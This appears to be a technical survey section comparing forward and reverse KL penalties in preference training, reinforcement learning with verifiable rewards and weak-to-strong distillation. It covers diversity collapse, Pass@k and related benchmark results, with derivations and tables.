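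Llama's improved score of 1.57 is still poor. A student would get the same score if it put all its probability on one reply that had only a 21% share under the reward model. As the match improved, the Llama student's average reply also grew from 108 tokens to 254, and its entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, so it became less varied by that measure.

The measure also counts a preference between two texts as a preference between two views. A long reply is usually far less probable than a short one, even if both mean the same thing. Xiao and colleagues suspect that differences in length explain why the reference model so often assigns nearly all the probability to one reply in a pair. Some of what they count as collapse may therefore have nothing to do with opinions.

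### Changing the penalty to forward KL

An earlier proposal kept a single penalty but replaced reverse KL with another divergence. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) extended DPO to a family of divergences that includes forward KL, Jensen-Shannon and the α-divergences, which run from reverse KL at α = 0 to forward KL at α = 1. In ordinary DPO, the constant $Z$ cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. Wang and colleagues proved a similar cancellation for these other divergences, so the student can still learn directly from pairs of replies.

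The table compares versions of Pythia 2.8B fine-tuned on the HH-RLHF preferences, one with each penalty. Accuracy is agreement with the human choices, and the last column is the share of word pairs that are distinct.

| Penalty | Accuracy (%) | Entropy | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.2 | 12.25 | 0.151 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 66.8 | 12.31 | 0.159 |
| α = 0.3 | 59.8 | 12.85 | 0.199 |
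| α = 0.5 | 61.7 | 12.90 | 0.206 |
| α = 0.7 | 57.4 | 12.98 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 54.3 | 13.01 | 0.210 |

Forward KL preserved the most variety, but its accuracy was close to 50%, the level of random guessing. A student that learned almost nothing from the raters would also keep the reference model's variety, so this result doesn't show that a student trained with forward KL can learn the majority view while keeping minority views. The same value of $\beta$ can also restrain the student more under one divergence than another, which makes the rows hard to compare. In a separate experiment on film reviews, where a classifier supplied the reward, reverse KL again gave the lowest entropy and forward KL the highest.

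Changing the divergence doesn't remove the bias that comes from the reference model either. As Xiao and colleagues point out, the target still multiplies the reference model's probability by a function of the reward.

Wang and colleagues also looked at calibration, because OpenAI had reported that RLHF made GPT-4 less well calibrated. They tracked ECE on the task of predicting which reply the raters chose. It rose as training went on, and a larger $\beta$ limited the rise. They prove that fine-tuning can increase ECE by at most

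$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[2\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_0)}\right].$$

The bound is too loose to be much help. ECE can't exceed 1, and the bound reaches 1 at a KL of 0.125 nats. A student reaches that KL by dropping about 12% of the reference distribution's probability mass. Even at a KL of 0.005 nats, the bound allows ECE to rise by 20 percentage points.

### Diversity loss in trained models

In one of the earliest direct measurements, Kirk and colleagues (2024) found that models trained with RLHF gave less diverse replies than models given only supervised fine-tuning, as *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that the loss appeared both among replies to the same prompt and across different prompts.

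Karouzos and colleagues then found where in training the loss of diversity occurred by testing Olmo 3, a family of 7-billion-parameter models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. They drew 16 replies per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the replies differed in meaning. The Think models learned to reason at length from texts by two larger models. The Instruct models learned to answer directly from more varied sources, starting from the fine-tuned Think model. RL-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The table gives changes as a percentage of the pretrained model's diversity.

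| Models | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | Not used | Not used | −7 | 93 |

The largest drop in diversity came from fine-tuning the Think models on texts by two models with similar habits. As with OLMo 2, forward KL didn't preserve diversity that the training texts lacked. DPO then removed much more diversity from the Instruct models than from the Think models, which had less left. The Think models' reinforcement learning stage, which uses no KL penalty, slightly increased diversity. So the reverse KL penalty explains at most part of the loss in current models, and the narrowness of the training texts seems to matter more.

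Some of the lost variety came from wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 38% of the drop remained on the programming test MBPP, and 83% remained on IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions. On PRISM, a set of conversations about contested topics, the Think models lost 78% of their diversity, which was among the largest losses. Their vocabulary stayed as varied or became more varied on many tasks, so a count of distinct words would not have shown the collapse.

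The stage that reduces diversity most also varies with the model. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens, while OLMo-2 models wrote stories. Fine-tuning cut it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5% in the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 14.9% and 25.6% in the 13-billion-parameter model. In another comparison, DPO lowered it from 2.35 to 2.17 and reinforcement learning with a reward model lowered it to 2.19, so skipping the reward model made little difference.

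### Losing the ability to take the other side

A student that gives the majority's view by default might still give the minority's when asked. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested this using everyday decisions with two reasonable options, each matching one side of a cultural difference such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained each model towards one side, then checked its default answers and whether it could answer from the other side when instructed.

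Under supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly every new question. With more training, they also got worse at following the instruction to take the other side, which they had done easily at the start. RLHF and DPO had the same effects, which were stronger with a weaker KL penalty. In most of the failures, the models also could not recognise which option matched the requested view. A little extra training on recognising the options restored much of the lost ability, mostly without changing the models' default. The preferences in these runs were normally unanimous, so the experiment shows the effects of a one-sided target but doesn't test how disagreement among raters turns into a one-sided target.

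Dierking and colleagues also propose a remedy that works on views instead of individual texts. A developer specifies how often each view should appear, and training maximises reward while keeping the student's mix of views close to those proportions. In theory, the result differs from ordinary RLHF only in the proportions of the views, and the distribution of replies within each view stays the same. A language model classifies each reply by view. In their experiments, the method raised reward on one cultural dimension while bringing the mix of views on another closer to the chosen proportions.

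### Disagreement or rater noise?

Sharpening is useful if the minority's choices are mistakes. Slocum and colleagues concede this, noting that raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in HH-RLHF and that researchers attribute much of this disagreement to random error. They suggest that such noise may be one reason quality drops as $\alpha$ approaches 1.

Suppose all the disagreement is error and every rater is equally error-prone. Two raters would then disagree 37% of the time if each picked the worse reply about a quarter of the time. The reward model would learn a preference of roughly 75–25 for every pair, even though each pair has one reply that is truly better. With $\beta=0.1$ and an even reference, the student would give the better reply more than 99.99% of the time, which is what we would want. A proportional student would copy the raters' mistakes and give the worse reply a quarter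 of the time.

If instead nobody made a mistake and a quarter of the raters simply want something different, the votes and the trained student would be the same, but the student would have lost a real minority's preference. The reward model can't distinguish the two situations because it is trained only on the vote shares.

The noise argument also doesn't apply to near-ties. If raters split 51–49 over two synonyms, neither word is a mistake, and using both does no harm. With $\beta=0.01$, the student would still use one of them 98% of the time. Slocum and colleagues think such effects may help explain why some words became far more common in academic papers after ChatGPT's release.

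Showing raters the same pair twice could help distinguish mistakes from differences in values. A rater who made a mistake will often choose differently the second time, while one with different values will usually repeat the choice. Engineers could then sharpen preferences only where the disagreement comes mostly from mistakes. Xiao and colleagues similarly ask the student to match the raters' proportions only on prompts with no single correct answer.

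## Training on checkable answers with either direction of penalty

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that can check an answer, such as whether a mathematics answer is right or a database query returns the correct rows. The student writes several replies to each problem, the program gives each reply a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not, and training makes the rewarded replies more likely. Many problems have several valid solutions, so the minority behaviour at risk is a correct method that the student seldom uses.

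### Why Pass@k can fall while accuracy rises

RLVR often raises accuracy on a single attempt but lowers Pass@k. A student that solves a problem with probability $a$ on each independent attempt has a Pass@k of $1-(1-a)^k$ on that problem, which rises with $a$. Average accuracy can therefore rise while average Pass@k falls only if the student improves on some problems and gets worse at others. Suppose it solves one problem on 50% of its attempts and another on 5%. Its average accuracy is 27.5% and its average Pass@64 is 98%. If training changes the two rates to 90% and 0%, average accuracy rises to 45% but average Pass@64 drops to 50%.

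The harder problem is vulnerable because it seldom affects training directly, while updates from other problems still change how the student answers it. At a success rate of 5%, GRPO's eight sampled replies are all wrong 66% of the time, and the student then learns nothing from the problem.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) saw this in *The Choice of Divergence* when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries. On the Bird test, GRPO without a KL penalty raised the accuracy of the student's most probable reply from 42.4% to 58.5%, but Pass@16 fell from 75.0% to 67.7%. They argue that a reverse KL penalty makes such losses worse and that a forward KL term can prevent them.

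### The optimum under a forward KL penalty

With $q_0$ for the reference model, the objective is

$$\sum_y q(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y q_0(y)\log\frac{q_0(y)}{q(y)}.$$

Raising $q(y)$ slightly changes this objective at the rate $r(y)+\beta q_0(y)/q(y)$. At the optimum the rate must be the same for every output, because otherwise moving probability from one output to another would improve the total. Calling the shared rate $\lambda$ and solving for $q$ gives

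$$q(y)=\frac{\beta\,q_0(y)}{\lambda-r(y)}.$$

Every probability must be positive, so $\lambda$ is larger than the highest reward. The sum of the probabilities falls as $\lambda$ rises, and exactly one value of $\lambda$ makes it equal to one.

Suppose the reference model gives a right and a wrong answer equal probability, with rewards of 1 and 0, and $\beta=0.1$. Then $\lambda$ must satisfy

$$\frac{0.05}{\lambda-1}+\frac{0.05}{\lambda}=1,$$

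so $\lambda$ is about 1.0525. The wrong answer keeps 0.05/1.0525, or 4.75%. Under a reverse penalty, the right answer's odds are $e^{10}$, about 22,000 to one, and the wrong answer keeps only 0.0045%. The table shows the wrong answer's share for other values of $\beta$.

| $\beta$ | Reverse KL penalty | Forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 29.3% |
| 0.5 | 11.9% | 19.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.0045% | 4.75% |
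| 0.01 | Practically zero | 0.50% |

As $\beta$ shrinks, the probability of the lower-rewarded output falls exponentially in $1/\beta$ under reverse KL, but only in proportion to $\beta$ under forward KL. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, but its proof shows only that every output keeps a nonzero probability, so it would still hold if an output's probability fell to 0.0045%.

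Giving the lower-rewarded output 4.75% of the time may be a benefit if a minority of people prefer that reply, but with checked answers it means the model is wrong 4.75% of the time.

A forward penalty also does less to keep the student away from outputs that the reference model almost never produces. Suppose the reference model writes a particular text once in a million replies, the checker wrongly rewards that text, and all other replies get no reward. At $\beta=0.1$, the best student writes that text 2% of the time under reverse KL and 90% of the time under forward KL. The same percentages would apply to an equally rare correct solution if the reference model's other attempts at the problem all failed, though a student would need about a million attempts to find it.

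### A rare solution that is equally correct

Suppose the reference model uses two correct methods in a ratio of 9 to 1, and both earn a reward of 1. Training multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, which is $e^{1/\beta}/Z$ under reverse KL and $\beta/(\lambda-1)$ under forward KL. The ratio therefore stays at 9 to 1 under either penalty, for any $\beta$.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses both optima to argue that the target causes the collapse, so a perfect optimiser would collapse too. If rewards differ, a small $\beta$ exaggerates the difference, as it does with human preferences. If rewards are equal, the target keeps whatever imbalance the reference model had. In one of the paper's examples, two good answers have rewards of 1.0 and 0.75, but the better one is 6.7 times rarer in the reference model.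 With a reverse penalty, the target favours the more common answer when $\beta$ is above 0.13 and the better one when it is below, so changing $\beta$ mostly changes which answer dominates.

Equal rewards explain why RLVR doesn't restore a neglected method, but not why Pass@k falls below its starting level. Suppose the reference model uses the common method 45% of the time and the rare method 5%, and is wrong the other 50%. At $\beta=0.1$, the target raises the rare method to 10% under reverse KL and 9.5% under forward KL. A student that reached either target on every problem would have a higher Pass@k than the reference model, so something must push real students away from the target.

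### Why students end up narrower than the target

One cause is probably noise. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write a random number that was either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either. Across several values of $\beta$ and several random seeds, all but one run ended with a student that gave only one of the numbers. Most settled on 1, which the starting model preferred. The target can explain a preference for 1, but not a run that settles on 2. When two answers earn the same reward, only the penalty constrains their ratio, and at $\beta=0.001$ it is too weak to correct much of the drift from random sampling.

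Another cause is that the student may be unable to represent the target. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the ideal target as the reference model with all wrong outputs removed. If no setting of the student's parameters produces that distribution, a small $\beta$ can push the student towards a few outputs that are reliably correct.

Suppose the reference model is right half the time, with its correct replies spread evenly over 100 solutions. One student still uses all 100 equally often but makes mistakes in 1% of its replies. Another always writes the same correct solution. The reverse KL from the reference is 0.64 nats for the varied student and 5.30 for the repetitive one, so the varied student scores higher at $\beta=0.01$ and the repetitive one at $\beta=0.001$. A forward penalty would be infinite for the repetitive student. But with a forward penalty at $\beta=0.001$,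 a student that is right 99.99% of the time and gives each of the other 99 solutions once in a million replies would still score higher than the varied one.

### Raising the reward for rare solutions

GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the target by paying more for good answers that the reference model seldom gives. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), takes the good answer $z$ that the reference model finds most likely and gives every other good answer $y$ the reward

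$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\log\frac{q_0(z)}{q_0(y)}.$$

Under a reverse penalty, the bonus exactly cancels the reference model's preference, so all good answers have the same probability in the target. In the 9-to-1 example with $\beta=0.1$, the rare method's reward rises from 1 to 1.22 and the target becomes 50–50.

The cancellation isn't exact under a forward penalty. The same bonus would give the rare method 62%, which is still much closer to an even split than 9 to 1 is. A bonus of 0.16 would be enough for an even split.

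In the two-number task, many MARA runs gave 1 and 2 almost equally often, and the method improved the trade-off between reward and variety under both penalties. The evidence from realistic tasks is weaker. GX-Chen and colleagues compared Qwen3-1.7B students on creative prompts, measuring reward from a model not used in training and the number of clearly different answers to each prompt.

| Student | Reward | Different answers |
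|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 4.01 |
| Standard reinforcement learning (RLOO) | 1.28 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 |

The standard errors on the last column are about 0.25, so only the forward KL student clearly improves on standard training. The comparison has no forward KL student without MARA, so we can't tell how much of that gain came from MARA. In two drug-design tasks, MARA found about 4% more distinct high-scoring molecules than the usual algorithm at the lower quality threshold, and 11–12% more at the higher one. The number of broadly different molecular structures didn't clearly increase.

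MARA equalises the probabilities of texts rather than methods, so a method that the student can phrase in many ways still gets a larger share. A checker that tests only the final answer accepts solutions with any amount of padding, so a student that matched the target exactly would mostly write padded solutions, for the same reason that preference matching produced gibberish. In practice, MARA adjusts only replies that the student has already sampled. This limits the problem, but it also prevents MARA from recovering a method that never appears in those samples.

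### Rehearsing problems the student can already solve

Li, Zhou and colleagues used forward KL differently, applying it only to problems the starting model could already solve most of the time. Before training, the starting model attempted each problem eight times, and they set aside the problems it solved at least six times (seven for Qwen models). On these problems, the student trained only to stay close to the starting model, using either forward KL or the Jensen-Shannon divergence. On the rest, it trained on reward alone.

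For forward KL, they sampled a reply to each problem from the starting model, kept the problem only if the reply was correct, and trained the student to make that reply more likely. This is ordinary fine-tuning on the starting model's correct answers, which they compare to rehearsal.

The table gives results, in percentages, for the Llama model trained on database queries. Spider is a second set of query problems from other domains. The last column gives the average Pass@k, with 8 to 64 attempts per problem, over six mathematics benchmarks that the training didn't cover.

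| Student | Bird, most probable reply | Bird, Pass@16 | Spider, Pass@16 | Mathematics, Pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

On Bird, the forward and reverse KL students performed almost equally, and every trained student had a lower Pass@16 than the starting model. The two differed on other tasks, where the forward KL student kept the starting model's mathematical ability, while the reverse KL student lost more of it than the student trained with no penalty.

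Training on mathematics gave similar but smaller gains. Llama's average Pass@k fell from 55.1% to 54.4% with forward KL, 51.8% with GRPO and 49.6% with reverse KL. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 65.4% to 70.4% with forward KL and 68.0% with reverse KL. On AIME 2025, however, the Qwen model's Pass@64 fell from 56.7% to 50.0% even with forward KL, and to 40.0% with reverse KL.

Rehearsal needn't cover many problems. In one Jensen-Shannon run, the rehearsal set contained only the problems solved in all eight attempts, which made up 8% of the data. Pass@16 was 73.5% on Bird and 87.2% on Spider, well above GRPO's scores. Using every problem for both reward and rehearsal raised Pass@16 on Bird to 76.6%, above the starting model's score, but lowered the accuracy of the most probable reply to 57.4%.

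These results support rehearsal more clearly than they support forward KL, because the forward KL students differed from the reverse KL baseline in the replies they trained on and in how the problems were divided. The strength of the term also matters. The Jensen-Shannon student in the table used a weight of 0.2, while the reverse KL student used 0.01. At 0.01, Jensen-Shannon reached only 68.1% on Bird's Pass@16 and 80.8% on Spider's, no better overall than reverse KL. The same weight can have a different effect under each divergence, but the comparison shows that a mass-covering term doesn't protect variety if it is too weak.

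### A mathematics experiment that favours reverse KL

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, found that a reverse penalty worked better than a forward one. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 12,000 mathematics problems. Unlike the usual GRPO penalty, theirs also counts how each token affects later divergence from the reference model. The table gives Pass@16 in percent, with and without a baseline that subtracts the average size of the penalty.

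| Benchmark | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Reverse KL, with baseline | Forward KL, with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 84.8 | 75.6 | 68.3 | 75.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 32.2 | 22.3 | 20.6 | 20.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 11.8 | 18.9 | 19.9 | 10.5 |
| AMC23 | 79.2 | 70.6 | 76.4 | 72.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 58.6 | 53.1 | 54.1 | 52.5 |
| Minerva | 48.0 | 46.4 | 47.8 | 46.9 |

Without the baseline, reverse KL scored higher than forward KL on five of the six benchmarks. Forward KL scored lower than GRPO with no penalty on four of them. Yao and colleagues suggest that forward KL keeps entropy higher than is useful for mathematics, which is consistent with the optimum derived above. At their $\beta$ of 0.01, a forward penalty leaves about 0.5% probability on the wrong option wherever the reference model is evenly split between right and wrong. With 20 such choices in a solution, about one solution in ten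 would contain an error.

But the result depends heavily on other details. Adding the baseline lowered reverse KL's MATH500 score by 16.6 points, more than the original gap between the two directions, and put forward KL ahead on that benchmark. On AIME 2025, adding the baseline moved reverse KL from behind to ahead. So this experiment is evidence against a general advantage for forward KL, but it doesn't establish that reverse KL is better for mathematics.

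The labels "forward" and "reverse" can also be misleading in this literature. GRPO code commonly estimates the penalty from each sampled token as $u-\log u-1$, where $u=q_0/q$. On average this equals the reverse KL. But if the code differentiates the estimate directly, the average gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[(1-u)\nabla_\theta\log q(y)\right]=-\sum_y q_0(y)\nabla_\theta\log q(y),$$

which is the gradient of forward KL at that prefix. GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO may have used forward KL by accident for this reason. A "reverse KL" baseline may therefore have trained with forward KL, and we would have to check its code to know.

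### When correct methods succeed at different rates

A forward penalty can also fail to preserve variety if $\beta$ is too small. *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) proves this for strategies, defined as groups of replies that training tends to strengthen or weaken together. On MATH-500, these groups roughly matched the solution methods a person would recognise.

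For forward KL, the proof follows from the optimum above. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the best strategy's reward and the second best's. Because $\lambda$ exceeds the highest reward, $\lambda-r$ is more than $\Delta$ for every strategy except the best, so each of them keeps less than $\beta q_0/\Delta$. Together they keep at most

$$\frac{\beta\,\bigl(1-q_0(\text{best})\bigr)}{\Delta}.$$

In the example with a right and a wrong answer, this limit is 5%, close to the exact 4.75%. Huang, Xu and Li prove similar results for reverse KL and Jensen-Shannon. In that example, a Jensen-Shannon penalty would leave the wrong answer in fewer than one in a billion replies, less often than reverse KL would, because the penalty for removing an output completely is limited. Li, Zhou and colleagues could still use Jensen-Shannon to preserve skills because no reward competed with it on the rehearsed problems.

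Even when every correct reply earns a reward of 1, two methods have different average rewards if they succeed at different rates. Suppose the reference model uses two methods equally often, and one is right 90% of the time and the other 80%. At $\beta=0.01$, $\beta$ is one tenth of the reward gap, as in the earlier example. If the student can change only how often it uses each method, the weaker method's share falls to 0.0045% under reverse KL and 4.75% under forward KL.

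If the student can instead learn to avoid the errors within each method, the best student still uses the weaker method 47% of the time under either penalty. The theorem assumes that the mix of replies within each method stays fixed, which Huang, Xu and Li justify only for a limited number of training steps. So the theorem describes a student that switches methods more easily than it improves at one.

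In the experiments, several forms of RLVR, including GRPO with a KL or Jensen-Shannon penalty, raised accuracy at first and then collapsed abruptly. For Qwen3-4B, GRPO scored 43.3% on the 2026 AIME with or without a KL penalty and 40.0% with a Jensen-Shannon penalty. None of the language-model runs is labelled forward KL, so the experiments don't test the forward KL part of the theorem.

### Matching a target instead of adding a penalty

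Adding a forward KL penalty is different from using forward KL to match a target. The penalty keeps the student near the reference model, while the reward, still averaged over the student's own replies, pulls it away. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that optimising this combination doesn't, in general, minimise forward KL to any fixed target. To match a target, an engineer chooses a distribution $p^*$ and minimises $\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,q)$, with no other reward. If the student can represent $p^*$, the choice of target alone determines which answers remain.

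Forward KL matching means fine-tuning on samples from $p^*$, but usually nobody can sample from it directly. A common approximation is to fine-tune the student on its own correct replies. When the target is a known distribution over short answers, *MaD-RL* (2026) turns the divergence into a reward and estimates the student's distribution $q$ by counting its replies. The gradients give a reward of $p^*/q$ for forward KL and $\log(p^*/q)$ for reverse KL. If the target is 50–50 and the student gives one answer 90% of the time and the other 10%, the forward rewards are 0.56 and 5, and the reverse rewards are −0.59 and 1.61, respectively. Both directions therefore push the student towards an even split.

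*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a similar rule by different reasoning. It attributes the collapse to maximising average reward and proposes dividing each reward by the student's probability of producing that outcome. If each update treats the divisor as fixed, this is forward KL matching with a target proportional to reward. In the 9-to-1 example, the two methods would then become equally common.

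Forward KL may contribute little to the best-known method of this kind for reasoning. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO). For each group of sampled replies, DMPO sets a target distribution in which a reply's probability grows exponentially with its reward. It computes the student's distribution over the group from each reply's average log-probability per token, so that long replies aren't at a disadvantage. It then adds the mismatch between the two distributions to the GRPO loss.

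They tested it on problems such as finding a short route through many cities, where many answers are valid but few are good. The students' solutions averaged 43.9% of the quality of a strong reference solution, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. When the problems were presented as images, the figures were 43.1% and 38.4%. Performance on mathematics improved by 2.0%.

Li, Li and colleagues credit the gains to approximating forward KL, but for numerical stability they measure the mismatch with squared error. Squared error is the same in both directions, so the results show that matching the target helps, but not that forward KL in particular does. DMPO can adjust only the replies in the group, and a method that the student uses 10% of the time is missing from 43% of groups of eight.

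Li, Zhou and colleagues' rehearsal is also a form of matching, since the student has no other objective on those problems. They tried α-divergences there too, and raising α from 0.2 to 0.8, towards forward KL, increased Pass@16 from 69.1% to 70.4% on Bird and from 80.1% to 83.6% on Spider. Even at α = 0.2, close to reverse KL, the student averaged 57.9% in mathematics, compared with 48.5% for the reverse KL baseline. Most of the difference between that baseline and forward KL therefore seems to come from how they applied the divergence, and less of it from the direction.

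Huang, Xu and Li apply forward KL to whole solution methods. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, suggests four methods for each training problem, and the student tries them all. An extra loss term measures how much the log-probability of each method's correct solutions has grown since training began. It uses forward KL to push the four methods towards equal growth. Equal growth preserves their original proportions, so a method that starts out one-ninth as likely as another stays one-ninth as likely.

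For Qwen3-4B, this raised average accuracy on the 2026 AIME to 56.7%, compared with 43.3% for GRPO, and Pass@128 was 32.6 points above the baselines. Giving GRPO the same suggestions without the balancing term left its accuracy at 43.3%, so the gain didn't come from the suggestions alone.

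## A weak teacher and a stronger student

In distillation, a perfect copy of the teacher is usually the best possible result. But when the student is more capable than the teacher, a perfect copy reproduces the teacher's mistakes. To do better, the student has to depart from the teacher's distribution, and it may then lose the teacher's uncertainty as well.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

Researchers at OpenAI set up this situation to study how people could supervise future models more capable than themselves. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and used it to label new examples. They then fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. On the language tasks the labels were probabilities, so the larger model was trained on the small model's confidence as well as its answers.

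They compared the student with its weak supervisor and with a "ceiling", the same large model trained on correct labels. The share of the gap that the student closes is the performance gap recovered:

$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{weak supervisor}}.$$

A student with 75% accuracy has a PGR of one half if its supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 90%. A student that imitates its supervisor perfectly has a PGR of zero.

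Across 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a model at the level of GPT-2. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap when they learned to predict which ChatGPT replies people prefer. Burns and colleagues think the method works because a large model has already learned the task well in pretraining, so the weak labels only need to indicate which task to do. The teacher's mistakes seem harder to learn, and larger students copied fewer of them than smaller students did.

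This advantage depends on not training for too long. With unlimited data, the student would eventually learn the teacher's mistakes too. On the language tasks, stopping each run when the student performed best would have raised PGR by 15 percentage points, but identifying that point requires correct labels.

### Letting the student overrule its supervisor

Burns and colleagues also tried an extra loss term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers. On a question with answers A and B, let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that the supervisor and the student give to A. Let $\hat q$ be 1 if $q$ is above a threshold and 0 if it isn't. With CE for cross-entropy, the loss is

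$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(p,q)+\alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(\hat q,q).$$

The research group EleutherAI points out that this is the same as training on the averaged label $(1-\alpha)p+\alpha\hat q$, so the loss is still forward KL, but towards a different target. Suppose the supervisor gives A 60%, $\alpha=0.5$, and the threshold is one half. The target for A is then 80% if the student already gives A more than half, and 30% if it gives A less. The student settles at one of those two figures and cannot end up at the supervisor's 60%.

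With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%, but it slightly hurt smaller students. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) describes a version in which the weight on the student's own answers starts at zero and rises during training.

EleutherAI's re-test used a supervisor with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 8 billion. The confidence loss beat ordinary training on 16 of 21 data sets, but the average gain was small enough to be due to chance ($p=0.135$). Burns and colleagues had also seen little benefit at roughly that scale, so the re-test doesn't contradict their result for much larger students.

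### The argument for reverse KL

The confidence loss changes the target, whereas *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (Yao, Yang et al., 2025) proposes changing the direction of the KL. When a strong image classifier sees a cat, it may give "tiger" more probability than "dog", which teaches the student something about how animals look. The paper argues that in a weak classifier, such small probabilities are mostly noise. Forward KL makes the student reproduce them, while reverse KL lets it concentrate on the answers to which the teacher gives high probability.

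The argument holds only if the teacher's most probable answers are mostly right and the probability it gives to other answers is mostly error. Yao and colleagues defend the first assumption by noting that their weak models were trained on correct labels. They also concede that reverse KL may amplify biases in the teacher's predictions and extreme noise.

### The theorem

They also prove a guarantee. Let $t$ be the true distribution over answers to a question, and let a bar denote an average over questions. If the student minimises reverse KL to the teacher, then under two assumptions

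$$\overline{\mathrm{KL}(t\,\|\,q)}\le\overline{\mathrm{KL}(t\,\|\,p)}-\overline{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)}.$$

The student's error is at most the teacher's error minus the disagreement between them. This holds if the set of possible students contains the truth and is convex, meaning that averaging the probabilities of any two possible students gives another possible student.

The proof resembles Pythagoras's theorem. In the geometric version, the teacher is a point outside a convex region, the student is the nearest point inside it, and the truth is another point in the region. The angle at the student is then at least a right angle, so the squared distance from teacher to truth is at least the sum of the squared distances from teacher to student and from student to truth.

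KL isn't a squared distance, but it obeys a similar identity:

$$\mathrm{KL}(t\,\|\,p)=\mathrm{KL}(t\,\|\,q)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)+\sum_y\big(t(y)-q(y)\big)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}.$$

The last term is the rate at which reverse KL changes when the student takes a small step towards the truth, which convexity makes possible. Because the student already minimises the average reverse KL, the step can't lower that average. The last term is therefore zero or positive on average, and dropping it gives the theorem.

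The guarantee compares the student with its teacher, not with a student trained on forward KL. Suppose a student can't distinguish two questions that have the same true probability of "yes". The teacher assigns "yes" a probability of 90% for one and 50% for the other. Reverse KL gives the student 75% for both, and forward KL gives it 70%. The table shows the average error, $\overline{\mathrm{KL}(t\,\|\,\cdot)}$, in nats.

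| True probability of "yes" | Teacher | Reverse-KL student | Forward-KL student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.119 | 0.007 | 0.026 |
| 70% | 0.118 | 0.006 | 0 |

The theorem holds in both rows, but reverse KL is the better choice only in the first. Most of the gain comes from averaging two inconsistent labels, which both forward and reverse KL do.

The theorem also doesn't show that uncertainty is noise, so it doesn't justify sharpening. The truth $t$ can itself be 60–40, and the guarantee is then about getting close to 60–40.

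### The assumptions and a softmax

Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, independently proved much the same theorem and noticed that convexity fails for ordinary classifiers. If engineers train only the last layer of a network, averaging the log odds of two possible students gives another possible student, but averaging their probabilities usually does not.

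This matters for the comparison between the two directions, because averaging log odds suits forward KL. Training only the last layer with forward KL makes the errors $p-q$ average to zero against every feature that the layer receives. If the truth is also a possible student, the log-ratio between student and truth is a weighted sum of those features, so the leftover term vanishes and

$$\overline{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,t)}=\overline{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,t)}-\overline{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

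Forward KL therefore also has a guarantee, and it covers the kind of student that people usually train. However, its measure of error becomes infinite if the student can give an answer that has zero probability under the true distribution. Reverse KL's guarantee uses a more practical measure of error but applies only to an unusual kind of student. The theorem does not seem to show an advantage unique to reverse KL.

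Mulgund and Pabbaraju approximately satisfy the convexity assumption by giving the student $k$ last layers and mixing their probabilities. The inequality then holds up to an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$. With 100 layers and reverse KL, larger GPT-2 models had a lower test loss than their GPT-2 teacher on all four language tasks. However, the improvement was smaller than the disagreement between student and teacher, which contradicts the theorem's inequality. They attribute much of this to a failure of the other assumption, since even students trained on correct labels couldn't match the truth. They didn't train forward-KL students for comparison.

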